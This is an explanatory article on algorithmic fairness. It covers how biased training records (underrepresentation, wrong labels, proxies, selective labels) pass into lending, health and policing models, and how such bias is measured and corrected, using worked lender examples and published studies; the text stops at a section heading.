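# Fair Predictions from Biased Data: How Bias Passes from Records to Models, and How It Is Tested and Corrected

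## What biased data and biased models are, and why one need not imply the other

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictive models treat some groups of people worse than others and what their makers can do about it. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The models are built from records of past cases, which often misrepresent some of the people in them. Scott Zoldi, the chief analytics officer of the credit-scoring company FICO, holds that a model built on such records need not repeat their faults, though many people believe it must. They disagree partly about how models work and partly because people use the word "bias" for several different things.

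### From records to a model

To build a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, a lender starts with a table of past borrowers, one row per person. Most columns hold inputs, such as income, years in the current job and missed payments. One column holds the label, which records whether the person repaid or defaulted. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a person's inputs into a prediction of the label. During training, a program compares the formula's predictions with the labels, adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this many times. Parametric Press' *The Myth of the Impartial Machine*, an explainer for lay readers, describes this cycle and the check that follows, in which developers run the best version on a test dataset not used in training.

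This procedure uses only the recorded label, which is the outcome entered in the data. The true outcome is what really happened, or would have happened. The two usually agree. But if a clerk enters a repaid loan as a default, training pushes the formula toward that mistake, and the test will probably not expose it because the test rows come from the same ledger.

### Two definitions

Some meanings of "bias" don't imply unfairness. In a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of small connected units, the bias is a constant that shifts the point at which a unit responds. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) traces this use to ADALINE, a simple learning machine that Bernard Widrow built in 1960. Statisticians also call a model biased when it is too simple to fit the pattern in the data. An article in Duke University's journal Judicature gives the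 example of a GPS system, which is "biased" toward a particular route but harms nobody.

A protected group is a population, such as a race, sex or age group, that the model should not treat unfairly. *Biased data* are records that misrepresent a protected group's members, features or true outcomes. The group may make up a smaller share of the records than of the population (underrepresentation), or its recorded labels may be wrong more often, or in a worse direction, than other people's (label bias). A *biased model* is one whose predictions or errors disadvantage a protected group by a stated fairness measure. The measure has to be stated because the same model can count as biased under one measure but not under another.

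So the two terms describe different objects, and a dataset can be examined before any model exists. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of software that reads facial expressions, therefore uses separate metrics for each. A dataset with little measured bias can still produce a model with unequal errors if the model's design or training introduces them, and a heavily biased dataset need not produce a biased model if the developers correct for it, for instance by giving some examples more weight. *Biased Heritage* (2025), on the same kind of software, makes the same distinction but warns that bias in a dataset, whatever its source, has the potential to affect the predictions, which is the most that the definitions alone can support.

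All four combinations occur, or easily could:

| | Model treats the groups alike | Model disadvantages a group |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate data** | A lender records every repayment correctly. Men and women have equally strong credit files and repay alike, and the model approves strong files. | A model designs one school curriculum from a survey of every child in the world. The result suits children with disabilities worst. |
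| **Biased data** | A lender's records contain few women. Their labels are correct, and strong files mean the same for them as for men, so the rule that fits the men fits the women. | A firm builds a model of the successful leader from its current leaders, nearly all white men. The model favors white men. |

The leadership model comes from Zoldi's own account of sample bias, in FICO's *The REAL Problems with AI*. The curriculum is a thought experiment by Lindloff and Siegert, who call the model unbiased and the problem discrimination, because the survey covers everyone and the model applies one standard to all. Under the definition above, the model is biased once someone names a measure on which disabled children fare worse, such as how badly the curriculum fits each group. Under either label, the problem occurs even though the data are complete and accurate.

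The example of the lender with few women on its books assumes that women and men follow the same pattern. If women's repayment depended on different inputs, a few dozen women would provide little data to learn from, and the model would fit the men. Still, the example has wider relevance. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) examined three sorts of data bias together, tested the resulting models on unbiased data, and concluded that the fairness literature overemphasizes underrepresentation in training sets, when other faults in the data can matter more.

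Evidence from a real lender also suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, fitted several models to the same 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, leaving out sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. One measure was the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the disadvantaged group's rate of favorable decisions by everyone else's, so that 1 means equal rates. A logistic regression, which weighs each input and adds up the results, scored 0.67, and a neural network scored 0.58. Reweighting the training examples raised the ratio to 0.85. Because the ratio doesn't account for who would have repaid, a true difference between the groups could explain some of the gap, but not the differences between models fitted to the same applications.

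The definitions do not cover whether a system should be built. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a hypothetical system that sets interest rates for payday loans, with unbiased data and no unfair difference between groups. The system belongs in the top left of the table, but one may still think that nobody should build it.

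### What Zoldi claims

Zoldi's position, in paraphrase, is that biased data do not have to produce a biased model. He said something close to this in a podcast that the research firm Corinium summarized in *Scott Zoldi*. Society's data are biased, he said, so companies need models they can show "do not necessarily reflect those biases". Zoldi has a doctorate in theoretical and computational physics from Duke University and has built AI models for more than 25 years, according to American Banker's *Building new technology at FICO*. FICO's company biography, *Scott Zoldi*, lists him as an inventor on 122 patents.

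He still considers biased data harmful. A FICO statement of December 2023 tells businesses to assume that all data are biased, "dangerous and a liability". Financial IT's *AI is a Tool Not a Magic Trick* (2023) carried the statement, and Retail Banker International ran it under Zoldi's byline. According to the statement, models that developers build naively on such data will reapply the biases in every decision. It recommends interpretable machine learning, meaning models whose learned relationships a person can read and judge. Developers inspect those relationships, demonstrate that the model does not discriminate, and keep monitoring it after release. Zoldi also thinks that dropping age, gender and race from the inputs is not enough. FICO's *Artificial Intelligence Explained* lists the belief that it is enough among the most common misperceptions he hears.

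The claim that biased data need not yield a biased model therefore depends on someone looking for the bias and removing it. Zoldi acknowledges in *Fighting Bias*, his FICO post about the company's own training method, that even this method can fail when the data are very heavily biased.

Under the definition used here, a model that would refuse every applicant from one group is biased on the day training ends, whether or not anyone has applied. Zoldi's catchier claim that "models aren't biased when they're built, they're only biased in production", quoted in a summary of a 2021 podcast from the software company PeopleReign, is therefore wrong if taken literally and should not replace the more careful version. He may have been talking about when harm occurs, since in an interview from the same year, CXOTalk's *AI Ethics and Responsible AI for Data Scientists*, he says that calling a model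 ethical means little until it affects customers.

Probably the best argument for Zoldi's position comes from the same interview, where he says that one could build infinitely many models for a given problem, some good and some bad. Researchers call a version of this idea model multiplicity, meaning that for almost any prediction problem, several models reach about the same accuracy. If some of them treat a protected group better than others do, the data alone do not determine how the group is treated, and the developer has a choice. The argument is weaker where the recorded labels are wrong for one group. Developers normally measure accuracy against those labels, so the fairer model may look less accurate and be excluded from the equally good candidates.

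FICO has a financial interest in the answer. FOX Business' *CEO of credit score giant FICO dishes on how company uses AI* reports that roughly half of the company's business is credit scores and the other half is software. FICO's software includes tools for detecting bias and explaining models, some of them patented. Zoldi is recommending a remedy that his employer sells, which is a reason to want evidence from people with nothing to sell, though not a reason to reject his claim. FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, told FOX Business that the company does not use AI in its consumer-facing models, so its three-digit credit score is not evidence for the neural-network methods Zoldi promotes.

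### "Bias in, bias out"

The opposing view has a slogan, adapted from the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Many people assume this view without arguing for it. The newsletter letter about payday loans opens by stating as known that biased data lead to biased machine learning. Zoldi himself partly agrees, remarking in FICO's *Under the Hot Rod Hood*, a recap of his interviews, that "AI is a representation of the data that's fed to it". His guest, the MIT lecturer Jordan Levine, replied that the garbage problem persists but that there are tools to deal with it.

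In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson compares prediction to a mirror. Prediction finds patterns in past data and projects them forward, on the assumption that the future will repeat the past unless something intervenes. If the records show more arrests of Black people than of white people, an accurate predictor of arrest will forecast more arrests of Black people. Deleting inputs that correlate with race cannot remove the difference without making the predictor less accurate. Mayson concludes that a racially unequal past "will necessarily produce racially unequal outputs", whether the prediction comes from an algorithm or a judge's hunch.

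A model's outputs for two groups can be unequal because the event really is more common in one group, or because the records distort how common it is. Mayson separates these possibilities. In the first case, the model may be accurate for both groups, and whether it counts as biased depends on the fairness measure. These points are consistent with Zoldi's view.

Mayson's and Zoldi's arguments conflict when the records are wrong. Mayson grants that arrest data may well exaggerate differences in offending, but nobody generally knows the true offending rates, so adjusting the model anyway produces a forecast that matches "neither the data nor any demonstrable reality". Zoldi's remedy assumes that inspection will reveal the faulty relationships. Mayson's objection that inspecting a model cannot show what really happened is the harder problem for his claim, and interpretability alone does not answer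 it.

Other writers make weaker statements that are easy to mistake for the slogan. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025), a proposal for governing training data, describes the literature as converging on the view that fairness depends fundamentally on the composition and coverage of the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of model training, cites extensive evidence that biases pass from data into models, including gender stereotypes about occupations in software that represents words as numbers. It adds that no theory yet predicts a model's behavior from the characteristics of its data, which means there is no general way to tell when a bias will pass through.

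Two studies challenge the slogan "bias in, bias out" from opposite directions. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) call it folk wisdom. They analyze records that exist only because a biased official chose to act, such as police records of what a search of a pedestrian found, and prove that an algorithm built on such records does not necessarily inherit the official's bias. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) find racial bias in data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending, and show that common models amplify it. If both results hold, a model's bias depends on more than the bias in its data.

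Rambachan and Roth say explicitly that biased data can still produce biased algorithms. Their proof assumes that any outcomes in the records are correct, so it does not cover label bias.

### A lender with wrong records

An invented example shows what label bias can do. A lender has records on 4,000 past applicants, all of whom received loans. Of these, 3,000 are from group A and 1,000 are from group B, the protected group. Half of each group have strong credit files and half have weak ones. In both groups, 80% of people with strong files repay, as do 20% of those with weak files.

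The records are correct for group A. For group B, they wrongly list half of the people who repaid as having defaulted, so they show 200 repaid loans instead of 400 among B's strong files, and 50 instead of 100 among its weak files.

| Group and file | Applicants | Truly repaid | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as defaulted | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 300 | approve |
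| A, weak | 1,500 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 | refuse |
| B, strong | 500 | 400 | 200 | 300 | refuse |
| B, weak | 500 | 100 | 50 | 450 | refuse |

The lender now trains a model that takes both group and file strength as inputs and maximizes accuracy on the recorded labels. The most accurate model predicts, for each row of the table, whichever outcome the records show more often, and approves applicants where that outcome is repayment. So it approves A's strong files and refuses everyone in B. None of the 500 people in B who would repay get a loan, compared with 1,200 of the 1,500 in A.

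This result came from training that worked as intended. The model's predictions match 3,150 of the 4,000 recorded labels (78.75%), while a rule that approved strong files in both groups would match only 3,050 (76.25%). Against the true outcomes, the rule is more accurate. It is right about 3,200 people (80%), and the model is right about 2,900 (72.5%). But the lender doesn't have the true outcomes. If it compares the two on test records with the same errors, it will choose the model, which refuses everyone in B.

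## Finding out how the training data are biased

The lender in the example compared two models on its own records and picked the one that refused everyone in group B. Before training either model, it could have checked who was missing from the records, which inputs revealed group membership, whose outcomes nobody had observed, and whether the recorded label meant the same thing in each group. Simple counts and calculations help with most of these checks. They help least with the label, even though wrong labels often do the most damage.

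### Who is missing

The obvious check is to compare each group's share of the records with its share of the population. Group B makes up 25% of the lender's records. That matches the population if B also makes up 25% of the people who want loans, but suggests that B is underrepresented if it makes up 40% of them.

Someone has to decide which population to compare the training data with. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, call this the reference population and argue that it should at least be the people on whom the developer will use the model. Even that population can be too narrow. If women know that a firm doesn't hire them, few will apply, and the firm's hires may then closely match its applicants despite the bias.

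The count also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Most institutions that audit their models don't fully know this, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), because they never asked, people declined to answer, or the records conflict. These gaps can change both the disparities that an audit reports and the correction it recommends. To test whether missing group labels changed a result, the paper compares a run that lacks some labels with one that has them all. It also compares two runs that have all the labels but use different random seeds, to measure how much the results vary by chance.

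Even a complete count cannot show whether the absent people follow the same pattern as the people present.

### Missing people compared with wrong labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Marina Ceccon and four colleagues measured how much each fault matters. They deliberately altered the training data in seven data sets often used in fairness research and left the test data unchanged. To create underrepresentation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. To create label bias, they changed the good label to the bad one for 20%, 80% or all of the people in that group who had the good label. The models did not receive group membership as an input. The researchers repeated each setting ten times.

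The table gives the average equal opportunity gap. Among people with the good outcome, the gap is the share the model correctly identifies in the advantaged group minus the same share in the disadvantaged group, so 0 means equal treatment. In the two medical data sets, the "good" outcome is the presence of disease, since a diagnosis brings care. The last column shows how well the other inputs predict the group, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction.

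| Data set and disadvantaged group | Unaltered training data | Group deleted | 20% of good labels flipped | All good labels flipped | Inputs reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.935 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.989 |
| Compas (reoffending), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.694 |
| Crime (violence by community), nonwhite | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.985 |
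| Folktables (employment), nonwhite people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.682 |
| German (credit), aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.794 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin disease), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.895 |

Deleting 80% of the group moved the gap by no more than 0.03 in any row. Deleting the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two rows, Adult women and the X-rays, and narrowed it for unmarried people. Flipping a fifth of the good labels clearly widened the gap in four rows, and flipping all of them did so in six.

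The figures for the five tabular data sets come from logistic regression, and the choice of model matters a little. When a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained on men alone, its gap for women on Adult rose from 0.10 to 0.30, so underrepresentation can do harm.

On Compas, the model became much worse for both groups after the researchers flipped every good label, even though the gap between the groups narrowed slightly. Among people who did not reoffend, the share it correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap alone therefore does not show whether biased labels have harmed both groups.

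Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two faults. With 20% of the good labels flipped, the gap was smaller in six of the eight rows when the disadvantaged group was left out of training entirely than when it was included. Most of these differences were well within the variation between runs. The largest was 0.13, for unmarried people, but leaving them out had already narrowed the gap by 0.07 when the labels were intact. The results support little more than the claim that leaving a group out can be better than including it.

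For example, suppose the lender trains its model on group A alone. The model learns to approve strong files and refuse weak ones. If the lender applies this rule to group B, it approves 400 of the 500 people who would repay, or 80%, the same rate as in A. When the model was trained on B's incorrect records, it approved none of these 500 people.

The researchers firmly say that none of this is a reason to stop including people. They suggest giving testing priority over training when carefully labeled records from disadvantaged groups are scarce. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) similarly warn in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* that collecting more examples, a standard remedy for bias, can make the problem worse when the new labels are also biased.

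The test data in the experiments were clean only in the sense that nobody had added further bias to them. If the original Compas labels misrepresented who reoffended, the test labels did too.

### Which inputs reveal the group

The last column of the table comes from a simple check for proxies, in which the developer trains a second model to predict group membership from the other inputs. The score is the AUC, the probability that this model ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen nonmember. Checking inputs one at a time can miss proxies, because several weak clues may identify a group when a model combines them.

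Proxies matter here mostly because they let a model learn a group's wrong labels as a separate pattern. The four rows with the highest scores also have the largest gaps once all the good labels are wrong. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports similar results for medical images. The researchers marked 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, and accuracy for that group fell further when the groups were easier to tell apart. When they were hard to tell apart, the group's accuracy mostly recovered because the model learned the correct pattern from everyone else. A derivation in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

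A high score does not by itself mean that a model will be unfair. The chest X-rays reveal sex almost perfectly, yet with unaltered labels they gave the smallest gap of all. The score also does not show why an input is associated with the group, or whether the input also carries real information about the outcome.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues collect three measurements in a Data Bias Profile. Two of them are the AUC for predicting the group and the representation difference, which is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. For the lender, the representation difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. It doesn't measure the groups' shares of the population, so somebody still has to supply those as a benchmark.

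The measurement for label bias is the clever part. The developer trains an ordinary model on the recorded labels and sees how well it separates recorded repayers from recorded defaulters. Wrong labels blur the two, so if only B's labels are wrong, the model should do worse on B. The *separation difference* averages two comparisons:

- the AUC within A minus the AUC within B;
- the chance that the model ranks a repayer from A above a defaulter from B, minus the chance that it ranks a repayer from B above a defaulter from A.

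Suppose the lender's model scores people by the recorded repayment rate for their group and file. The rates are 80% for strong files and 20% for weak files in group A, and 40% and 10% in group B. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.80 within A and 0.70 within B, a difference of 0.10. Across groups, a recorded repayer from A has a 0.92 chance of outscoring a recorded defaulter from B, while a recorded repayer from B has a 0.64 chance of outscoring a recorded defaulter from A, a difference of 0.28. The average of the two differences is 0.19, whereas with correct records it would be zero.

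The measure works on the lender's data, but it fails if the lender drops the group column and the model uses only file strength. The within-group difference then stays at 0.10, while the cross-group difference becomes −0.10. The two cancel, so the measure is zero even though the records are as wrong as before.

In the researchers' tests, each measurement rose when they added the matching kind of bias and stayed fairly flat when they added another kind. The weakest result was on Compas, where the separation difference barely changed as they flipped more labels. Compas has weak proxies, so the same cancellation may be the cause, but the separation difference rose on Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

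The profile was a good guide to unfairness on the two data sets used to demonstrate it. For Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, it showed strong proxies and considerable label bias, and the model was very unfair. For Folktables it showed little of either, and the model was much fairer. Removing the strongest proxy helped on Adult and did little on Folktables, as the profile had suggested. These results are encouraging, but two contrasting examples cannot show how often such predictions would be right. The profile also has no thresholds for how much bias is too much. Its developers describe it as a proof of concept, which seems accurate.

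### Whose outcomes nobody observed

Everyone in the lender's records received a loan, but a real lender also refuses some applicants and knows the outcomes only of those it approved. This is the problem of selective labels. The lender can count how many people in each group have no known outcome and compare their inputs with those of approved borrowers, but it can't tell from its records whether they would have repaid. A model that looks fair among past borrowers may therefore be unfair among applicants, particularly if the earlier approvals were biased. To find out, the lender has to approve some people it would normally refuse, or learn how they repaid loans from other lenders.

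Observed outcomes can also mislead. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that uses one model to approve loans and an older one to set interest rates. If the older model charges one group higher rates, more people in that group will default. The records will then show a real difference in default rates that the bank helped to create. Studying only the approval model won't reveal this, so the diagnosis has to include the bank's other decisions.

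These problems are common. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmark data sets that researchers use to test fairness methods, drawn from finance, criminal justice, hiring and other areas. They judged that 85% included only a selected part of the people or outcomes, that in 85% the decision-maker's other policies affected the outcome, and that 69% used an imperfect proxy for the real target as the label. About 60% had all three problems.

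### A label that measured the wrong thing

The direct check for label bias is to compare the recorded labels, one group at a time, with the best available measurement of the outcome. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) calls such measurements "gold standard" labels, but most data sets do not have them.

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. An employer who wants good workers may train a model to predict performance reviews, and if reviewers rate some groups lower than their work deserves, the model will learn to do the same.

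In the classic case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that chose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of risk scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

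The program did not use race. Its purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the following year's medical costs. It predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so testing the program against its own label, cost, would have revealed little bias.

The researchers could also link the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results, and they found that at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. With the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. A score that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. To explain the lower cost, the researchers point to barriers such as transportation and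 work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. Each row shows whom the model placed in the top 3%:

| Label the model predicts | Black share of selected patients | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
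| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, though the model predicted cost somewhat less well. The study's best-known figures, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a simulation, and no retrained model achieved that increase. The simulation replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally healthy.

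The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's financial and health regulators then wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth, telling it to either show that the program, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported. Optum, the UnitedHealth company behind the program, thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Optum argued that cost was only one element in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

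The study had already examined which patients doctors enrolled, and 19.2% of them were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors corrected very little of the bias, so Optum's defense is weak.

*A Causal Perspective on Label Bias*, which also uses a care program as its example, states the general rule that a substitute label can cause harm when its relation to the true outcome differs between groups. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers look for several possible labels and compare them. The hospital could do this because it already had a second measure of health.

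### Searching the records for wrong labels

With only one label per record, a developer can still look for labels that seem wrong. The best-known method is confident learning. The developer trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this with different parts until every record has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The method flags a record when the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. If it flags far more records in one group, that group's labels are worth checking.

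Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested this on images in which the label is an outline of an object. In a collection of 30,000 face images, they shrank the outlines on some of the pictures of women. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3% when they shrank the outlines on a quarter of those pictures, and to 15.0% when they did so on half. For men it stayed near 3%. But when they shrank the outlines on every picture of a woman, the signal weakened, because the model had learned the shrunken outline as normal. Confident learning detects inconsistent labels, so it can miss a bias that runs consistently through the data.

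Another approach estimates how strongly each training record influences the model's predictions, on the theory that mislabeled records have unusually large influence. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, flipped 20% of the labels in one class of a set of handwritten digits and found nearly 90% of them this way, though digits are an easy case because anyone can see the right label. On chest X-rays, the mislabeled images also had higher influence scores.

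Errors in the lender's records are harder to find. Confident learning normally treats a prediction as confident if it is at least as high as the average prediction for records with that label. With one set of averages for everybody, it flags 600 of A's 3,000 records and 50 of B's 1,000. The labels on all 650 flagged records are correct, and the method misses all 250 wrong labels. Because it flags only 5% of B's records and 20% of A's, B's even look more accurate.

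Li and colleagues "decouple" the method by giving each group its own model and cutoffs. This works much better on the lender's data. The method now flags the 300 recorded defaults among B's strong files, and borrowers had actually repaid 200 of those loans.

### What the records cannot show

But suppose B's records are right, and people in B really repay 40% of the time if their files are strong and 10% if their files are weak. The lender would have exactly the same records, so the separation difference would again be 0.19 and the decoupled method would flag the same 300 defaults, but now all 300 would be genuine. No calculation on these records can tell the two situations apart. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their own measurements may be unable to distinguish corrupted data from data that reflect a real difference between groups.

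Assumptions can narrow the possibilities, such as that both groups repay at the same rate, or that errors occur at random within a group. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) ask instead how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They looked at COMPAS, whose developers can check its scores against arrests but not against crimes. Suppose that 12% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested, enough to make the true reoffending rates equal for Black and white defendants. Under most assumptions about which defendants escaped arrest, the racial gaps in the tool's errors would then be larger than they appear in the arrest data. This kind of analysis helps in deciding how much to worry about label errors, but it cannot show whether those unrecorded reoffenders exist.

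Finding out how the training data are biased requires evidence from outside the records, such as surveys. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. This is good evidence that drug arrests are a biased label for drug offending. Outside evidence can also support a label. The limited research on violent crime suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for those crimes.

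Measuring the outcome again is usually better when possible, as with the hospital's laboratory results. Parikh and colleagues note that a small set of verified labels can confirm a suspected bias directly. A lender could compare a random 60 of the 300 recorded defaults among B's strong files with the bank's payment receipts. About 40 of those people will turn out to have repaid if the records are wrong in the way the example assumes, and none will if the records are right.

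## Predicting whether a model will inherit the bias in its data

Sometimes a prejudiced person decides whose outcomes enter the records used to train a model. The economists Rambachan and Roth worked out that whether the model inherits the prejudice depends largely on what it is trained to predict. The same prejudiced decisions can make the model either harsher on the group the decision-maker disliked or more lenient toward it.

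### Bias reversal

The main example is a police search. The labels are selective because police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search. The officer estimates the chance of finding something from the recorded facts and from unrecorded observations, such as how the person behaves. The officer searches anyone for whom this estimate reaches a threshold, and prejudice lowers the threshold for one group.

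In the formal model, finding contraband is worth 1, finding nothing is worth 0, and every search reduces the officer's payoff by c. A prejudiced officer gets an extra payoff, τ (tau), from searching someone in the disliked group. The officer therefore searches people outside that group if their chance of carrying contraband is at least c, but searches members of the group if the chance is at least c − τ. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, because the officer acts as if searching the group were rewarding in itself.

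In a hypothetical example, there are 1,000 pedestrians in group A and 1,000 in group B, the protected group. Half of each group look risky to the police. Of these, 30% carry contraband, and 10% of the others do, so the true rate is 20% in both groups. Police search only the risky-looking half of A, but they search everyone in B. This would happen if police searched people in A who had at least a 25% chance of carrying contraband, but people in B who had at least a 10% chance.

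Nobody records who looked risky, so a model trained on the search results can learn only one rate for each group. It predicts 30% for A and 20% for B. If the police now use the model to choose whom to search, they will be more suspicious of A, although the two groups carry contraband equally often. Unprejudiced police would have searched only the risky-looking half of each group, and the model would have predicted 30% for both, so the prejudice against B lowered B's predicted risk.

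The general proof works the same way. Among members of B who look identical in the records, the officer searches everyone whose chance of carrying contraband, by the officer's private estimate, is above a threshold. The model predicts the average contraband rate among the people searched. If the officer becomes more prejudiced against B, the threshold for B drops and the officer searches more people. Each of them is less likely to be carrying contraband than anyone the officer was already searching, so adding them lowers the average. The threshold for A doesn't change, so neither does the prediction for A. More prejudice against B therefore lowers the model's prediction for B relative to A, which Rambachan and Roth call *bias reversal*.

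The proof compares more prejudice with less. It does not establish that the resulting model is fair, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether it is. They argue only that if the model is unfair to B, a model trained on searches by unprejudiced police would be even more unfair.

In lending and hiring, prejudice produces fewer records of the disliked group, but the reversal still occurs. Suppose the lender's loan officer could see how strong each application was but did not record it. The officer approved everyone in group A but, out of prejudice, only the strong applicants in group B. In the correctly labeled records, 50% of A's borrowers repaid and 80% of B's did. A model trained on these records will rate B's applicants far above A's, although half of all applicants in each group would repay.

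The prediction for B is 30 points too high. Rambachan and Roth point out that prejudice makes the predictions less accurate in this case but more favorable to the group. The higher predictions may not help the group much, since the lender would make many loans to people who cannot repay them. Favoritism can have the opposite effect. If a college lowers its bar to admit more students from one group, a model trained on admitted students' grades may become less favorable to that group.

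### Two ways to restore the bias

Rambachan and Roth then change what the model predicts. The developer could train it on the police's decisions, using everyone the police saw, to predict who gets searched. Or the developer could keep contraband as the label and fill in the missing outcomes by treating everyone the police didn't search as clean. The searches in the example then give three quite different models:

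| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Effect of more prejudice against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 30% | 20% | Lower predictions for B |
| Whether police search the person | 50% | 100% | Higher predictions for B |
| Contraband, counting the unsearched as clean | 15% | 20% | Higher predictions for B |

The proofs for the second and third rows are even simpler. When police lower the bar for searching people in B, they search more of them and may find more contraband, but the number of people in the calculation stays the same, so neither rate can fall. Prejudice changes the label itself in these two models, whereas in the first it changes only who is in the training data.

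The lender would have the same problem. A model trained to predict the officer's approvals would predict approval rates of 100% for A and 50% for B. If the lender counted refused applicants as defaults, the model would predict repayment rates of 50% for A and 40% for B.

Developers train models in both ways. According to Rambachan and Roth, models that automate hiring commonly predict the human decision. In an early case from the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applicants and based it on past admission files. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had. The British Medical Journal wrote that the program was not adding bias but "merely reflecting that already in the system".

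Filling in missing outcomes is more common in medicine, where an untested patient may be recorded as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) calls this "disparate censorship" when doctors test some groups less than others, and warns that a model trained on such labels could amplify the bias. The model would learn from sick patients in the less-tested groups who were labeled healthy.

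*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* measured how much of a prejudice passes into a model that predicts human evaluations. The researchers took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated these scores as correct. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by the same average amount, up to 2.5 points each, and trained models on the altered scores. The models did not receive gender as an input, but they received the text of résumés, essays, letters and transcripts in numerical form.

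The researchers admitted the 20% of applicants whom the model ranked highest. As they increased the men's advantage, the share of women fell steeply, reaching almost zero at 2.5 points. The class's average original score also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

They had also derived a formula to predict how much bias the model would inherit. It multiplies the gap added to the labels by a measure of how well the model's inputs reveal gender, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The measure came to 0.91, so the formula predicted that about 91% of the added gap would pass into the model. The researchers measured the model's actual bias by rewriting each application to read as a man's or a woman's, and the results followed the prediction fairly closely. With no added bias, the model slightly favored women. The researchers think this is because the text failed to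 capture some relevant qualifications that are more common among women, so the model used gender as a proxy for them.

### When the model cannot see the group

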